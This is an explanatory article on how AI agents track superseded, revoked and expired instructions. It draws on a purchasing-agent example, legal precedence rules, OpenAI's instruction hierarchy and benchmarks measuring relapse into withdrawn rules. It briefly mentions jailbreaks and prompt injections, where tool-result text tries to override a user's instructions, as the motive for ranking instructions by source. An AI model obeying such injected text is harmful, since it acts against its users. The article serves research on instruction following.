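# How AI agents handle superseded instructions and outdated documents

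## What it means for an instruction or document to be out of date

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task with tools that let it search, read files, write code, send messages or place orders. It may work on one task for hours or months, and instructions and documents accumulate during that time. A budget falls, a policy gets a new version, a manager withdraws an approval or a supplier goes out of business, but the older text usually stays where the agent can read it. An instruction, policy or approval is in force if the agent should follow it now. Text is stale if it is no longer true or no longer in force but the agent can still access it. An agent that acts on stale text can do damage even when it is following exactly what a person told it to do.

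### How text reaches an agent

A language model's only record of a task is the text that the surrounding software sends it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, describes how this text grows. The model writes a message to a tool, and the software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation, and calls the model again with the longer text. This repeats until the model marks its turn as finished.

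An agent's workspace is everything it can read while it works, and this text comes from many authors. The system prompt holds standing guidance from whoever runs the product. *Prompt Governance?* (2026), a paper on how companies steer AI systems with plain language, contrasts this guidance, which has higher priority and should persist across interactions, with the user's prompt, which expresses one immediate request. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, contains project rules that a coding agent loads at the start of each session. Retrieved documents are passages found by searching a larger collection. Stored memory consists of notes from earlier sessions, and a tool result can be almost anything, from a web page to a colleague's email. The model also has trained knowledge, which it learned before the task began and which can also be out of date.

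A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long task the software has to drop some of the text. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT cuts a conversation that grows too long, favouring the newest and most relevant parts, and the user may not know which parts the model can still see. Another method is compaction, which replaces old context with a summary. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say compaction lets GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from November 2025, work coherently across several context windows. But a summary can keep a figure and leave out the later message that changed it, or the name of the person who set it.

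The message format that OpenAI describes has no field for a date. Its five fields are the sender's role, the recipient, the content, optional settings, and a flag that ends the turn. Messages appear in the order they arrived, which is a poor guide to when their content was written. For example, if the agent looks up a 2023 policy this afternoon, the policy lands at the end of the conversation, after this morning's correction.

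### A purchasing agent

Suppose a furniture maker lets an agent buy its supplies. In January the finance director tells the agent that it may place orders of up to 5,000 euros without asking anyone. In April the director lowers the limit to 2,000 euros, but the old limit remains in an instruction file and in the agent's own notes. The agent picks suppliers from a list that a colleague compiled two years ago, and some of the firms on it have since moved, merged or closed. The director has also allowed the operations manager to approve single orders above the limit. In May the manager approves the purchase of a sanding machine for 3,400 euros, but withdraws the approval two days later, before the agent has placed the order.

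### How an instruction ends

The 5,000-euro limit is superseded because a later instruction on the same matter has replaced it. The approval for the sanding machine is revoked because someone entitled to withdraw it did so, and nothing replaced it. Had the manager written "valid until Friday", the approval would have expired on Saturday without a further message. While the approval stood, a one-time exception suspended the 2,000-euro limit for a single order, but the limit still applied to every other purchase. The supplier list is out of date because the facts have changed, although nobody cancelled it. An instruction can go out of date in the same way, for example if the director once told the agent to order timber from a certain mill because it delivers overnight, and the mill has since closed its local depot.

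A formal system would need a fixed set of such states, but the practical reason to distinguish them is that they determine which rule applies after the newer instruction is withdrawn. Under Minnesota's rules for its own statutes, when the legislature repeals a law that had itself repealed an older law, the older law does not come back unless the legislature specifically provides for it. By that logic, if the finance director scraps the 2,000-euro limit, the agent's earlier 5,000-euro limit does not return. An exception works differently. According to the International Law Commission's *Fragmentation of International Law* (2006), a United Nations report on conflicts between legal rules, a special rule normally leaves the general rule in force, and the general rule applies in full wherever the special rule does not. So once the manager withdraws the approval for the sanding machine, the 2,000-euro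 limit applies to it again without anyone having to restate it.

The legal comparison only partly fits AI agents. In Minnesota, a lawsuit that began under a law before its repeal may continue under that law. An agent allowed to do the same would finish buying the sanding machine because it had started the paperwork on Monday, which is what the manager wanted to prevent. Minnesota also does not treat a law as repealed just because the reason for it has gone or nobody uses it, and this rule suits agents better. An agent that reports the closed depot and asks what to do is better than one that decides for itself which of its orders no longer serve a purpose.

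### Announced and unannounced changes

An explicit update names what it replaces, as in "The limit is now 2,000 euros, ignore the earlier figure." An implicit update makes an earlier statement invalid without mentioning it. If the operations manager writes that the company gave up its Rotterdam warehouse last week, every standing instruction to deliver there is void. The agent has to connect that message to the delivery instructions, which it may have read months earlier.

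Legislatures distrust this kind of inference and limit when it can be made. In Minnesota, a later law repeals an earlier one by implication if the two are irreconcilable, or if the later law sets up a complete system meant to replace the earlier one. Under this test, a new purchasing policy that covers the whole subject would replace old rules it never mentions, but a memo about printer toner would not.

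How an agent can check whether text is stale also depends on whether the text describes something or orders something. The supplier list is a description, so the agent can check it by opening a firm's website or asking for a quotation. The spending limit is an order, so the agent can find out that it is 2,000 euros and not 5,000 only from a record of the director's decision or by asking the director. Many real instructions combine the two. "Use this mill, because it delivers overnight" contains a command and a claim that the agent can check. If the claim is false, the command is in doubt but not cancelled.

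### Why the newest text is not always right

*Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* (2012), a paper on formal models of legal reasoning, defines three maxims that lawyers use to resolve conflicts between rules. Under *lex posterior*, a later norm takes precedence over an earlier one. This resembles the obvious policy for an agent, which is to follow whatever it read last. The other two maxims limit the first. Under *lex superior*, the norm from the higher source prevails, and under *lex specialis*, a norm for specific circumstances prevails over one for general conditions.

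The clearer limit is that a newer text does not supersede an older one if its author lacks the authority to change it. Suppose a supplier emails the furniture maker in June to say that account holders may now order up to 10,000 euros without sign-off. The email is the newest text on spending limits in the workspace, but it does not change the furniture maker's limit, because a supplier cannot set a customer's budget.

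It is harder to tell whether a later general instruction replaces an earlier specific one. Suppose the director told the agent in February to buy solvents only from one firm, whose safety papers the company had checked, and in May told it to buy from the cheapest firm on the list from now on. The Minnesota Legislature directs readers of its laws to give effect to both provisions if they can. If they cannot, the special provision stands as an exception to the general one, unless the general one came later and the legislature plainly meant it to prevail. Under that rule, the agent would keep buying solvents from the first firm and buy everything else from the cheapest. A reader may be unable to tell from the two instructions alone whether the director meant that.

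Even between two rules of similar scope, the later date matters more in some settings than in others. The International Law Commission found the principle that a later rule prevails to be strongest when both texts belong to one regime, meaning they are institutionally linked or serve similar aims. It warned against extending the principle automatically to treaties with different parties. Similarly, in an office, the finance director's new limit replaces the finance director's old one, but it does not obviously replace an older rule from the safety officer.

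The most recent instruction may not be in force yet. For laws passed in the same session, Minnesota gives priority to the one enacted last, but only from the day it takes effect. Database designers similarly distinguish recorded time from valid time. If the director had written on 20 April that the new limit would start on 1 May, an agent would still have been allowed to make a 4,000-euro purchase on 25 April.

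The maxims can also conflict. *Revision of Defeasible Logic Preferences* gives the case of Bob, a foreigner who applies to join an army to obtain citizenship. The army relies on the higher of two conflicting norms, and Bob replies that the other norm covers precisely his situation. The International Law Commission declined to rank specificity against date in general and left the choice to context. Sometimes the information needed to apply a maxim is missing. *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) gives an example in which a general norm gives way in the special case of asparagus. Nobody knows who issued the norms or when, so they can be ranked only by specificity. An agent with three undated notes about spending is in much the same position, except that its notes may be equally specific, in which case none of the maxims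 can determine which note to follow.

Research on automated compliance checking has also largely neglected time. *Three Decades of Formal Methods in Business Process Compliance* (2024), a review of this research, found only two studies that considered timing in laws.

### Ranking by source, and OpenAI's rule

AI developers have focused mostly on the equivalent of *lex superior*, which they call the instruction hierarchy. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) traces the idea to Wallace and colleagues in 2024. Each instruction has a privilege level based on how much the system's designer trusts its source, and when instructions conflict, the one with the higher privilege prevails. System messages usually rank first, then user messages, then tool results. The main worry behind the hierarchy was attacks such as jailbreaks, in which a user tries to override the system's safety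 instructions, and prompt injections, in which text in a tool result is meant to override the user's instructions. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes the hierarchy, which determines which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict, from ordinary instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction.

That leaves two instructions from the same source unranked, although instructions most commonly go out of date when the same source issues a new one. Ranking by source can also favor an outdated instruction. If the system prompt contains the old Rotterdam address and a user supplies the new one, an agent that follows the hierarchy strictly will send the timber to Rotterdam.

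OpenAI adds a rule about time, giving priority first to instructions with higher authority (*lex superior*) and then to later instructions at the same level (*lex posterior*). The levels run from root, which nothing in a conversation can override, through system, developer and user down to guideline. Tool results, quoted text and the model's own earlier messages have no authority by default. The model should follow all applicable instructions. An instruction stops being applicable if it conflicts with a higher one, if the model suspects a mistake in it, or if a later message at the same level supersedes it. A later message supersedes an instruction if it "contradicts it, overrides it, or otherwise makes it irrelevant", for instance by changing the context of the request. OpenAI has no separate rule for specific instructions, so the model has to work out what the director intended in order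 to protect the solvent rule.

The words "otherwise makes it irrelevant" cover implicit updates, under a looser test than Minnesota's. OpenAI partly offsets this by saying that when a model cannot tell whether a user has changed the subject, it should lean towards treating the earlier context as still relevant, using the time between messages as one cue.

This wording dates from October 27, 2025. OpenAI revised the rulebook in December 2025 and August 2026, and its release notes for those revisions cover topics such as teenage users and false premises but not the rule on superseded instructions. OpenAI rejects the newest-text policy for the rulebook itself, saying that a model should follow the version it was trained on and ignore earlier and later ones.

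Under this rule, the director's April message to the purchasing agent supersedes the January one, and the supplier's email has no authority. The manager's withdrawal counts if it arrives as a user message. If the agent finds it in an inbox through a tool, it is by default only information, although OpenAI also wants a model that is unsure where an instruction came from to ask before taking any consequential step. The rule is less clear about files. A user who asks a coding agent for a new feature implicitly gives authority to the project's AGENTS.md, but OpenAI defines supersession between messages, so the model has to use its own judgement when two policy files disagree.

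All this describes intended behaviour. OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully reflect the document. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" and present tests of how well models follow it.

For agents that act over long periods, OpenAI also says the user and the agent should agree on a scope of autonomy, so that the agent doesn't have to rely on searching the conversation. The scope should preferably be a structured record with fields for the allowed tools, the maximum cost and the latest time. Only the original user or developer can approve a change to it, and any sub-agents must respect that change. Every scope also needs a timer, after which the agent stops until someone confirms a new scope. The furniture maker's record would show a maximum cost of 2,000 euros and a date on which the agent must stop buying and ask.

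## Withdrawn instructions that keep shaping a model's behaviour

Under OpenAI's rule, a model should stop following an instruction once a later message supersedes it, but models don't do so reliably. Suppose the finance director asks the purchasing agent to attach a second supplier's quotation to every order, then drops the requirement a month later. If the agent keeps collecting second quotations, its behaviour shows residue, because it still follows a withdrawn instruction. *Dead Text or Binding Clause?* (Zhu, 2026) calls each such case a relapse. In one of the paper's examples, a coding model defined a helper function that the user had cancelled, directly beneath a comment describing it as removed.

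### Relapse compared with forgetting

Forgetting is the opposite error, in which a model drops a requirement that is still in force. One might expect a forgetful model to be good at letting go of cancelled rules, but the two errors don't trade off that neatly. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, ran 240 scripted conversations with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 8 billion parameters. The user added, changed and withdrew formatting rules, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. The model met 89% of the rules in force at the first turn and only 65% at the eighth. Meanwhile it kept meeting roughly 9 to 13% of the withdrawn rules, however long the conversation had run. (Varshney and Yadav left out rules that a response often satisfies by accident, such as a ban on the word "very".)

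Training a model to follow constraints more reliably seems to make it more likely to follow cancelled ones too. After Varshney and Yadav trained the same model to follow constraints in single messages, it met 85% of the rules in force on a separate test set, up from 80%, but its relapse rate also rose, from 13.0% to 16.4%.

### Cancelled helper functions

Zhu's test set, RELAPSE-Code, isolates the effect in code with 67 Python problems. Executable checks test whether each solution passes the unit tests, contains the required function and uses only Python's standard library. The scripted user states the problem, then asks for two, five or eight extra helper functions, which can be empty and have names such as `audit_log` and `sanitize_args`. The user later cancels the second helper by name and asks the model to keep the code lean, while the other helpers stay in force. In the delayed version,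 unrelated requests, such as noting the running time in the documentation, come between the helpers and the cancellation. A control version has no cancellation. A program inspects the finished code and counts a relapse only if the cancelled function is defined and no instruction still in force requires it. Mentioning the function in a comment does not count.

With the delayed cancellation, the 8-billion-parameter model qwen3-8b relapsed in 1.1% of cases with two helpers, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. When the cancellation came immediately, the rates were 0.7%, 10.5% and 30.4%. About 23% of cases showed a relapse right after the cancellation, and further conversation did not detectably change that share. The model met about 98% of the requirements still in force, so it was not neglecting requirements in general. With eight helpers, it had to write seven nearly identical stubs and leave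 out an eighth, and the repeated pattern may have led it to include the cancelled one. Zhu names attention that copies earlier text as one possible mechanism, but did not examine the models' internals to test this.

Two stronger models, qwen3-max and kimi-k2.7-code, never relapsed in 600 and 594 cases respectively, which puts their true relapse rates below roughly half a percent.

The scripts in RELAPSE-Code contain only user messages, and the model writes a single program at the end, so it has never written the helper before the user cancels it. Because the model complies almost perfectly with helper requirements still in force, Zhu infers that it would have adopted the cancelled one too. A working agent would also see the cancelled function in each of its own earlier outputs, and RELAPSE-Code does not measure how much that adds to the effect. The prompts are in Chinese, and the error tested,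 an unwanted empty function, is nearly harmless.

### Ledgers, tombstones and reminders

Zhu's remedy, called ReBIND, keeps a ledger outside the model. Each requirement has an entry with its text, an executable check and a history. When the user revokes a requirement, its entry becomes a tombstone, which the software keeps but no longer enforces. Before the model writes any code, the software compiles the requirements in force into one numbered specification, which the model reads in place of the conversation. Zhu observed no relapses in 2,968 cases, which is not very surprising because the cancelled helper doesn't appear in the specification.

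Zhu compared three methods under the same limits on attempts and tokens (the units in which models process text), to separate the ledger's benefit from that of extra attempts. Retrying with a checker that had no information about revocations left a relapse rate of 25.0%. Giving the checker the ledger cut the rate to 2.5%, and compiling the specification in advance cut it to zero. The study's headline gain of 19.2 percentage points compares compilation with the checker that lacked the ledger, on matched pairs of runs. Compilation gains only 1.2 points over the checker that had it. Most of the benefit therefore comes from having some part of the system consult a record of the revocation.

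Compilation used 1.49 times as many tokens per delivered task. Between 6 and 11% of the resulting programs could not be parsed, compared with 0.2% for the plain conversation in one comparison. Average scores fell by about 3 points. A version that picked a different repair for each type of violation was not detectably better than plain retries.

Zhu also tested a simpler method, adding one sentence to the conversation. A reminder that the user had revoked the named requirement lowered the relapse rate from 13.5% to 8.7%, while an irrelevant note of similar length, about document numbering, left it at 14.0%. The most effective sentence told the model what to do instead: keep the implementation lean and define no helpers beyond those still required. It lowered the rate to 4.7%. The reminder achieved about a third of the effect of compilation, and the sentence about what to do instead achieved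 about two-thirds. The evidence for the reminder is not strong, however, because one of the stricter statistical tests gave a borderline p-value of 0.083.

Varshney and Yadav found that naming withdrawn rules can make a model more likely to follow them. They gave Llama a compiled list of the rules in force and measured a relapse rate of 14.8%, close to the 13.0% in ordinary conversation. When the list also named the withdrawn rules under a "do not follow" heading, the rate rose to 38.0%. They attribute this to priming, in which any prominent mention of a rule, even a negated one, makes a small model more likely to carry it out.

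The two results come from different models and tasks, and Zhu's note named a single function, while the list named every withdrawn rule. Both results are compatible with a cautious design that keeps the tombstones in a record for the software to read and gives the model only the instructions still in force. If the model must be told about a withdrawal, describing the wanted behaviour seems safer than listing forbidden items.

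### Changes that a user rejects or accepts

A user can also propose a change and then decide against it. Nothing is superseded or revoked, because the proposal was never in force, but its text remains in the conversation and the model should disregard it.

*You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces Intent-Eval, a benchmark that compares rejected changes with accepted ones. It contains 414 tasks in tool calls, programming, database queries and school mathematics. The user reveals each task one piece at a time, and the model replies after every message.

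Models perform worse when a fully specified task is split over several turns, even if the user never changes an instruction. Laban, Hayashi, Zhou and Neville, whose tasks Intent-Eval adapts, had already measured this drop in performance. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put it at approximately 30% for all the models in the earlier study. Laban and colleagues attributed the drop mainly to models becoming less reliable over many turns. Liu and colleagues instead attribute it to a mismatch between what users express and what models take them to mean, and point out that the simulated users never corrected a model's wrong assumptions. In Intent-Eval, average accuracy over eight models fell 36.3 points, from 91.7% when the user gave the whole task in one message to 55.4% when the user spread it over several.

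Chen and colleagues therefore made four matched dialogues for each task, to separate the effect of a change of mind from this much larger loss. In one task, a chef buys 4 bags of onions, each bag weighs 50 pounds, and a pound costs $1.50. In the uninterrupted dialogue, these facts appear one at a time, and the right answer is 4 × 50 × 1.50 = $300. The clarified dialogue adds two questions after the number of bags, such as why that number matters for the result, and the answer stays the same. In the other two dialogues, the user suggests that the chef bought 2 bags, then either writes "Ignore that revision", which leaves the answer at $300, or accepts the change, which makes it $150. The weight and price come afterwards, so the model must carry the right number of bags through the rest of the conversation.

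Chen and colleagues also put the whole task, including any proposal and decision, into a single message. These controls show what happens without a long dialogue, and whether the revised task is harder on its own. The table gives accuracy averaged across the eight models.

| What the user does | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| States the original task | 91.7% | 55.4% |
| Adds neutral questions | not tested | 51.0% |
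| Proposes a change and accepts it | 85.1% | 49.9% |
| Proposes a change and rejects it | 84.2% | 47.4% |
| States the revised task directly | 90.9% | not tested |

In the multi-turn dialogues, scores fell by 8.06 points when a proposed change was rejected and by 5.55 when it was accepted, compared with the uninterrupted dialogue. More than half of each drop may be due to the interruption, since two neutral questions from the user also lowered scores by 4.43 points. The proposal and decision account for the remaining 3.63 points after a rejection and 1.12 after an acceptance. The single-message results are stronger evidence that changes of mind confuse models, because scores fell by 7.52 and 5.74 points, respectively, without a long dialogue that could explain the drop. The revised tasks were hardly any harder than the original ones when the user stated them directly.

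The larger loss comes from the dialogue in which a proposed change is rejected and the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues call the problem "mentioned-as-in-effect confusion", in which a model treats content as a current requirement because someone mentioned it. To test this, they examined wrong answers that ten models gave after a proposal was rejected or accepted, where the same model had been right in the uninterrupted dialogue. The rejected proposal appeared in 59.6% of the new errors after a rejection, and the superseded requirement appeared in 31.0% of those after an acceptance. These figures only roughly measure the influence of withdrawn content, because the automatic check also covered explanations and code comments, and an answer can contain an old number without depending on it.

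Some individual errors are clearer. In one problem, Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user proposed raising Jairus's rate to $0.90, then rejected it. GPT-5.6-Luna still used $0.90 and calculated the difference in their earnings as $8 instead of $6. In another problem, the user accepted an increase in a car payment from 20% to 21% of a $2,400 paycheck, but Claude Sonnet 5 kept using 20%.

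The effect of repeated changes of mind also accumulates. On four models, Chen and colleagues repeated the interruption up to four times before the user revealed the rest of the task. Four rounds of clarification lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while four different proposals, each rejected in turn, lowered it by 20.8. A manager who thinks aloud in the chat with the purchasing agent may therefore do more harm than one who decides first.

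### Training models to let go

Chen and colleagues used the gap between single messages and dialogues to train models. Their method, Intent-OPSD, starts with two copies of the same model, a teacher and a student. The teacher stays fixed and receives a complete, clean statement of the task that matches the user's decision. This is the 4-bag version after a rejection and the 2-bag version after an acceptance. The student receives the whole dialogue and writes the final answer. The method adjusts the student so that, at each position in that answer, its next-token probabilities move closer to the teacher's. After training, the student works from the dialogue alone.

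Across four models with 7 to 26 billion parameters, average accuracy in the multi-turn dialogues rose from 40.3% to 51.1%. Conventional fine-tuning on the teacher's correct answers reached 47.4%.

But the new method did not make these models less sensitive to rejected changes. Their average accuracy rose from 46.1% to 59.4% in uninterrupted dialogues, but only from 31.5% to 38.6% after a rejection, so the gap widened from about 15 points to 21. Conventional fine-tuning did slightly better after rejections, at 39.1%. Much of the student models' improvement came from learning to assemble a task from pieces, which is useful but a different skill from ignoring a rejected change. Chen and colleagues say that rejected changes remain difficult.

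Varshney and Yadav found a related problem when they trained Llama to list which rules were in force and which the user had withdrawn, then answer accordingly. On familiar types of rule, the trained model listed both correctly in 92% of turns. However, it sometimes relapsed into following rules it had listed as withdrawn. On a test set that included new types of rule, its relapse rate was 24.6%, compared with 13.0% for the untrained model. Removing the training examples that contained relapses had not helped, apparently because the model never saw a relapse marked as wrong.

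The researchers then gave the model pairs of its own responses, most of them contrasting a relapse into a cancelled rule with a response that followed the current rules. A short round of training to prefer the better response cut the relapse rate to 9.4%. Training on pairs that only penalised breaking current rules made relapse more common, which fits the earlier sign that training a model to obey rules also makes it more likely to follow cancelled ones. The improved model scored 6.5 points lower than the original on a standard test of instruction following.

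### Whether stronger models still have the problem

Zhu's two stronger models showed no relapses, while every model in Intent-Eval's main comparison did worse after a rejected change. More capable models did lose less in Intent-Eval. Averaged over the four areas, the loss after a rejection was about 19 points for Qwen3-8B, 9 for GPT-5.6-Luna, 3 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 2 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. After an accepted change, Claude Sonnet 5 did about a point better than in the uninterrupted dialogue. The two neutral questions lowered its score by about 7 points, mostly in programming, which was a larger loss than after a rejected change.

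The studies also measure different things. Zhu checks whether one named function is present, which a capable model can get right by leaving an item off a list. Chen and colleagues score the whole answer, so an arithmetic error counts as much as using a rejected number. Chen's models also reply throughout the dialogue and may already have worked with the proposed value before the user rejects it, whereas Zhu's models read everything before they start writing.

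Coding agents that see the full history before they start resemble Zhu's stronger models, at least on average. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 combinations of model and agent software five programming tasks, and varied only the conversation that led to the final requirements. The agents succeeded in 78.8% of runs when the request stated the requirements directly, 81.1% when it replaced an earlier rule, and 80.3% when it cancelled a temporary one.

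Results for individual cases were less stable than those averages suggest. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded on the direct request, it failed on at least one of four equivalent histories. Agents failed in 13 cases when an instruction was cancelled, and in 19 when the same requirements were just stated twice. Some of the 35 failures are probably due to chance, since agents vary from run to run, and Wu and colleagues have no figure for how many cases would fail if the direct request were run four more times.

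A simple correction during a dialogue also lowers a strong model's accuracy only slightly. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, had users revise details twice in a conversation. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 99% to 97% on school mathematics and from 80% to 77% on database queries. When the user switched twice to a different but related task, its accuracy fell to 87.5% on mathematics and 65% on database queries. Model size mattered here as well. GPT-5.4 nano lost considerably more accuracy on mathematics than the two larger models in its family, although all three did almost equally well when the user stated the problem in a single message.

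Strong models also make more errors when users revise their requirements more heavily. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, on tasks whose requirements users repeatedly replaced and withdrew. The share of fully correct answers fell from between 58% and 64% when the user stated the final task directly to between 18% and 26% in the hardest dialogues. It fell more for Claude Opus 4.7 than for the smaller Qwen3.5-122B. Dialogue length explains little of the drop. Dialogues with the same number of turns but no revisions scored 0.734 on average, close to the 0.778 for a single message, while those with revisions scored 0.469.

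Not all of that loss is residue. Zhang and colleagues inspected the agents' work and found that the agents often correctly omitted goals the user had deleted. In tool calls, agents commonly put the new value in the wrong field. Even when the researchers gave Qwen3.5-122B the exact final requirements alongside the old conversation, its score rose only from 0.367 to 0.549, well below the 0.778 for a clean request.

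The better models can drop a plainly cancelled item from a short list. Withdrawn instructions still affect them mainly when a task changes during a dialogue and the model has to carry the right values forward. It is unknown whether their near-perfect record on cancelled items would hold for longer lists. The error rate for qwen3-8b was also close to zero with two helper functions, and Zhu tested no more than eight, whereas the purchasing agent could easily accumulate fifty standing instructions in a few months.

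## Tracking which instructions are in force

Every time an agent with fifty standing instructions acts, it has to work out which of them still apply. Under OpenAI's rule, the model gathers every instruction that might be relevant and sets aside those that no longer apply. The alternative is to keep a record of each instruction's status and update it whenever someone changes the instruction. Zhu's ledger keeps this record outside the model. *When Instructions Change* (Yang, 2026) describes StateIF, which trains a model to write such a record before it answers.

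### Instructions as objects with a status

Most earlier work on long conversations treats instructions as a list that only grows, or ranks them by source. StateIF represents each instruction as an object with eight fields. Four of them are an identifier, the instruction's text, its source (system, user or assistant) and the turn in which it first appeared. A scope field records whether the instruction applies for the whole session, the current turn, a set number of turns, or as long as some condition holds. The other fields are the instruction's status, the instruction that last changed that status, and the trigger for a conditional instruction.

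An instruction can have one of six statuses. It is active if the model should follow it now. Superseded, revoked and expired mean roughly what they have meant so far. A conditional instruction is dormant while its condition is false. An instruction is in conflict if it is overridden by one from a higher source, as when a user's request for prices is overridden by a system message that protects them.

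Seven actions change these statuses:

| Action | Example | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Add | "Attach a second quotation to every order." | The new instruction becomes active |
| Override | "The limit is now 2,000 euros." | The old limit becomes superseded |
| Revoke | "Stop collecting second quotations." | The instruction becomes revoked |
| Except | "Skip the quotation this once." | The instruction is superseded until the exception expires, then active again |
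| Conditional | "If an order contains solvents, tell the safety officer." | The new instruction is dormant, and active while the condition holds |
| Reaffirm | "Remember, the limit is 2,000 euros." | Nothing changes |
| Expire | The last turn in the instruction's scope has passed | The instruction becomes expired |

An instruction under a temporary exception has the same status as one that a new value has permanently replaced, and only the field that names the cause distinguishes them. If the cause is an exception with a limited scope, the instruction takes effect again when that scope ends. The table has no action that restores an instruction when someone revokes its replacement, which matches Minnesota's rule for repealed laws. It also has no entry for an exception that someone withdraws early, as the operations manager did with the sanding machine.

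Yang uses separate statuses because revoking an instruction is different from giving it a very low priority. An agent sets aside a low-priority instruction only when it conflicts with another. Nothing else in the purchasing agent's instructions concerns second quotations, so the agent would keep collecting them even if the request for them were ranked last. Once that request is revoked, it should have no effect on what the agent does.

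The objects don't capture everything about authority. The finance director and the operations manager would both count as "user", so the record alone can't show whether one may change the other's instructions.

### A dialogue turn by turn

In the following dialogue, the finance director gives all the instructions and the agent places one order per turn from the third turn on.

| Turn | The director writes | What changes | In force for this turn |
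|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Ask me before any order above 5,000 euros. Attach a second quotation to every order." | Both instructions become active | 5,000-euro limit; second quotation |
| 2 | "The limit is now 2,000 euros." | The new limit supersedes the old one | 2,000-euro limit; second quotation |
| 3 | "Order the hinges, and skip the second quotation this once." | An exception suspends the quotation rule | 2,000-euro limit; no second quotation for the hinges |
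| 4 | "Order the plywood." | The exception expires and the quotation rule returns | 2,000-euro limit; second quotation |
| 5 | "Stop collecting second quotations. Order the glue, and copy in the warehouse on this order and the next." | The quotation rule is revoked; the warehouse instruction becomes active for two turns | 2,000-euro limit; copy in the warehouse |
| 6 | "Order the varnish." | Nothing | 2,000-euro limit; copy in the warehouse |
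| 7 | "Order the screws." | The warehouse instruction expires | 2,000-euro limit |

By the seventh turn, the record contains five instructions, but only one is in force. A list that only adds instructions would still hold all five, including two different limits.

### Scoring omission and residue

The agent can now go wrong in two ways. If it spends 3,000 euros on screws without asking, it violates an instruction in force, which Yang calls omission. If it attaches a second quotation to the order, it follows an instruction that is no longer in force, which is residue. A score based only on the instructions in force would give full marks to the order with the unwanted quotation.

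StateIF therefore subtracts a penalty:

score = *s* − 0.2 × (*L* / *N*)

Here *s* is the average compliance with the instructions in force, from 0 to 1. *N* is the number of lapsed instructions (superseded, revoked or expired) that the system can check, and *L* is how many of them the answer still follows. A program checks instructions about things like length or format, and a language model grades the rest on five levels. A lapsed instruction counts as followed only at a grade of 0.75 or above, because the grader makes most of its mistakes at 0.25 and 0.5. Without that threshold, grading errors alone would cause 77.8% of turns with 18 lapsed instructions to be rejected.

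The filter accepts an answer as training material if it scores above 0.95, a threshold that becomes more lenient as the number of checkable lapsed instructions grows. With four, an otherwise perfect answer that follows one of them scores exactly 0.95 and fails. With five, it scores 0.96 and passes. With 18, an otherwise perfect answer could follow four and still pass. However, the system generates five answers per turn and keeps the one with the highest score, so among otherwise equal answers it picks the one that follows the fewest lapsed instructions.

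Revoked prohibitions are hard to score. Suppose a user tells a model not to write in the first person and later lifts the ban. If the next answer contains no "I", the model may still be obeying the ban, or it may have had no reason to use the word. StateIF leaves such cases out. A language model sorts the instructions by whether they require something to be present or absent, and only those that require something visible count towards residue. Searching for words like "not" wouldn't work, since 60.2% of the instructions that contain a negation also require something visible. Pure prohibitions make up 37.8% of all lapsed entries, so more than a third of the possible residue goes unmeasured. If the purchasing agent still avoids a supplier after the director has lifted a ban, it may overpay for months without any single order looking wrong.

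The test in Varshney and Yadav's *StateWise* excludes only rules that the model satisfies by chance more than 10% of the time, so it keeps some prohibitions. For example, ordinary prose nearly always contains commas, so an answer without any is good evidence that a cancelled ban on commas is still having an effect. Keeping such prohibitions matters because, after the first rounds of training in *StateWise*, relapses were concentrated in a few types of rule, including bans on commas and digits. StateIF's filter would presumably discard both bans.

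An agent can also sometimes satisfy both the old instruction and its replacement. If a user raises a limit from 500 words to 800, a 400-word answer complies with both limits. If the director's limit falls from 5,000 euros to 2,000, a 1,500-euro order does too. StateIF doesn't count residue when an answer gets full marks on both instructions.

### Training a model to write the record

Yang generated the training data with three language-model agents. A user agent changes the instructions over 30 turns, sometimes indirectly or in the middle of a long message. In about 40% of turns it adds only compatible requests, so that the model also sees turns without conflicts. An instruction agent updates the record. An assistant agent answers using the record, which it reads as plain sentences, for example that the user asked for a risk note in turn 2 but revoked the request in turn 5. In an earlier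 version, the assistant agent saw the status labels and copied them into 35.4% of its reasoning traces, which would have taught the trained model to refer to a record it never sees. Filtering left 12,900 of 17,800 turns.

The next step was to fine-tune Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters to write the current record at the start of their reasoning. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the models for following active instructions and for writing a record that matched the instruction agent's, and penalized them for residue. Smaller penalties discouraged repetitive reasoning and invented instructions. Residue from an instruction that the user had just revoked brought a larger penalty, and the training gave extra weight to a rule that had just returned after an exception. The trained model rebuilds the record from the dialogue at every turn, without help from the instruction agent.

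On five public benchmarks with nine metrics between them, the trained models beat the originals by the following average margins, in percentage points:

| Model | All nine metrics | Multi-turn metrics | Single-turn metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 6.4 | 6.5 | 6.1 |
| 8B | 10.3 | 11.1 | 8.7 |
| 32B | 12.7 | 14.7 | 8.6 |

For Yang, the larger gains on multi-turn metrics show that the method helps where instructions change. The benchmarks only weakly support this.

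### What the benchmarks measure

The largest gain, 24.9 points for the 32B model, came on SysBench. *SysBench* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a model follows a fixed system message over five user turns, and the metric used here counts only the fully correct turns before the first error. Some users ask for things the system message forbids, but all of its instructions stay in force throughout.

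*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) contains conversations of 50 turns, and in some of its test sets the user adds or replaces constraints along the way. The judge checks only the constraints active at each turn. It would catch a model that keeps writing in capitals after the user has switched to lower case, because that breaks the new constraint, but it would miss a model that still follows a replaced constraint when doing so doesn't break the new one.

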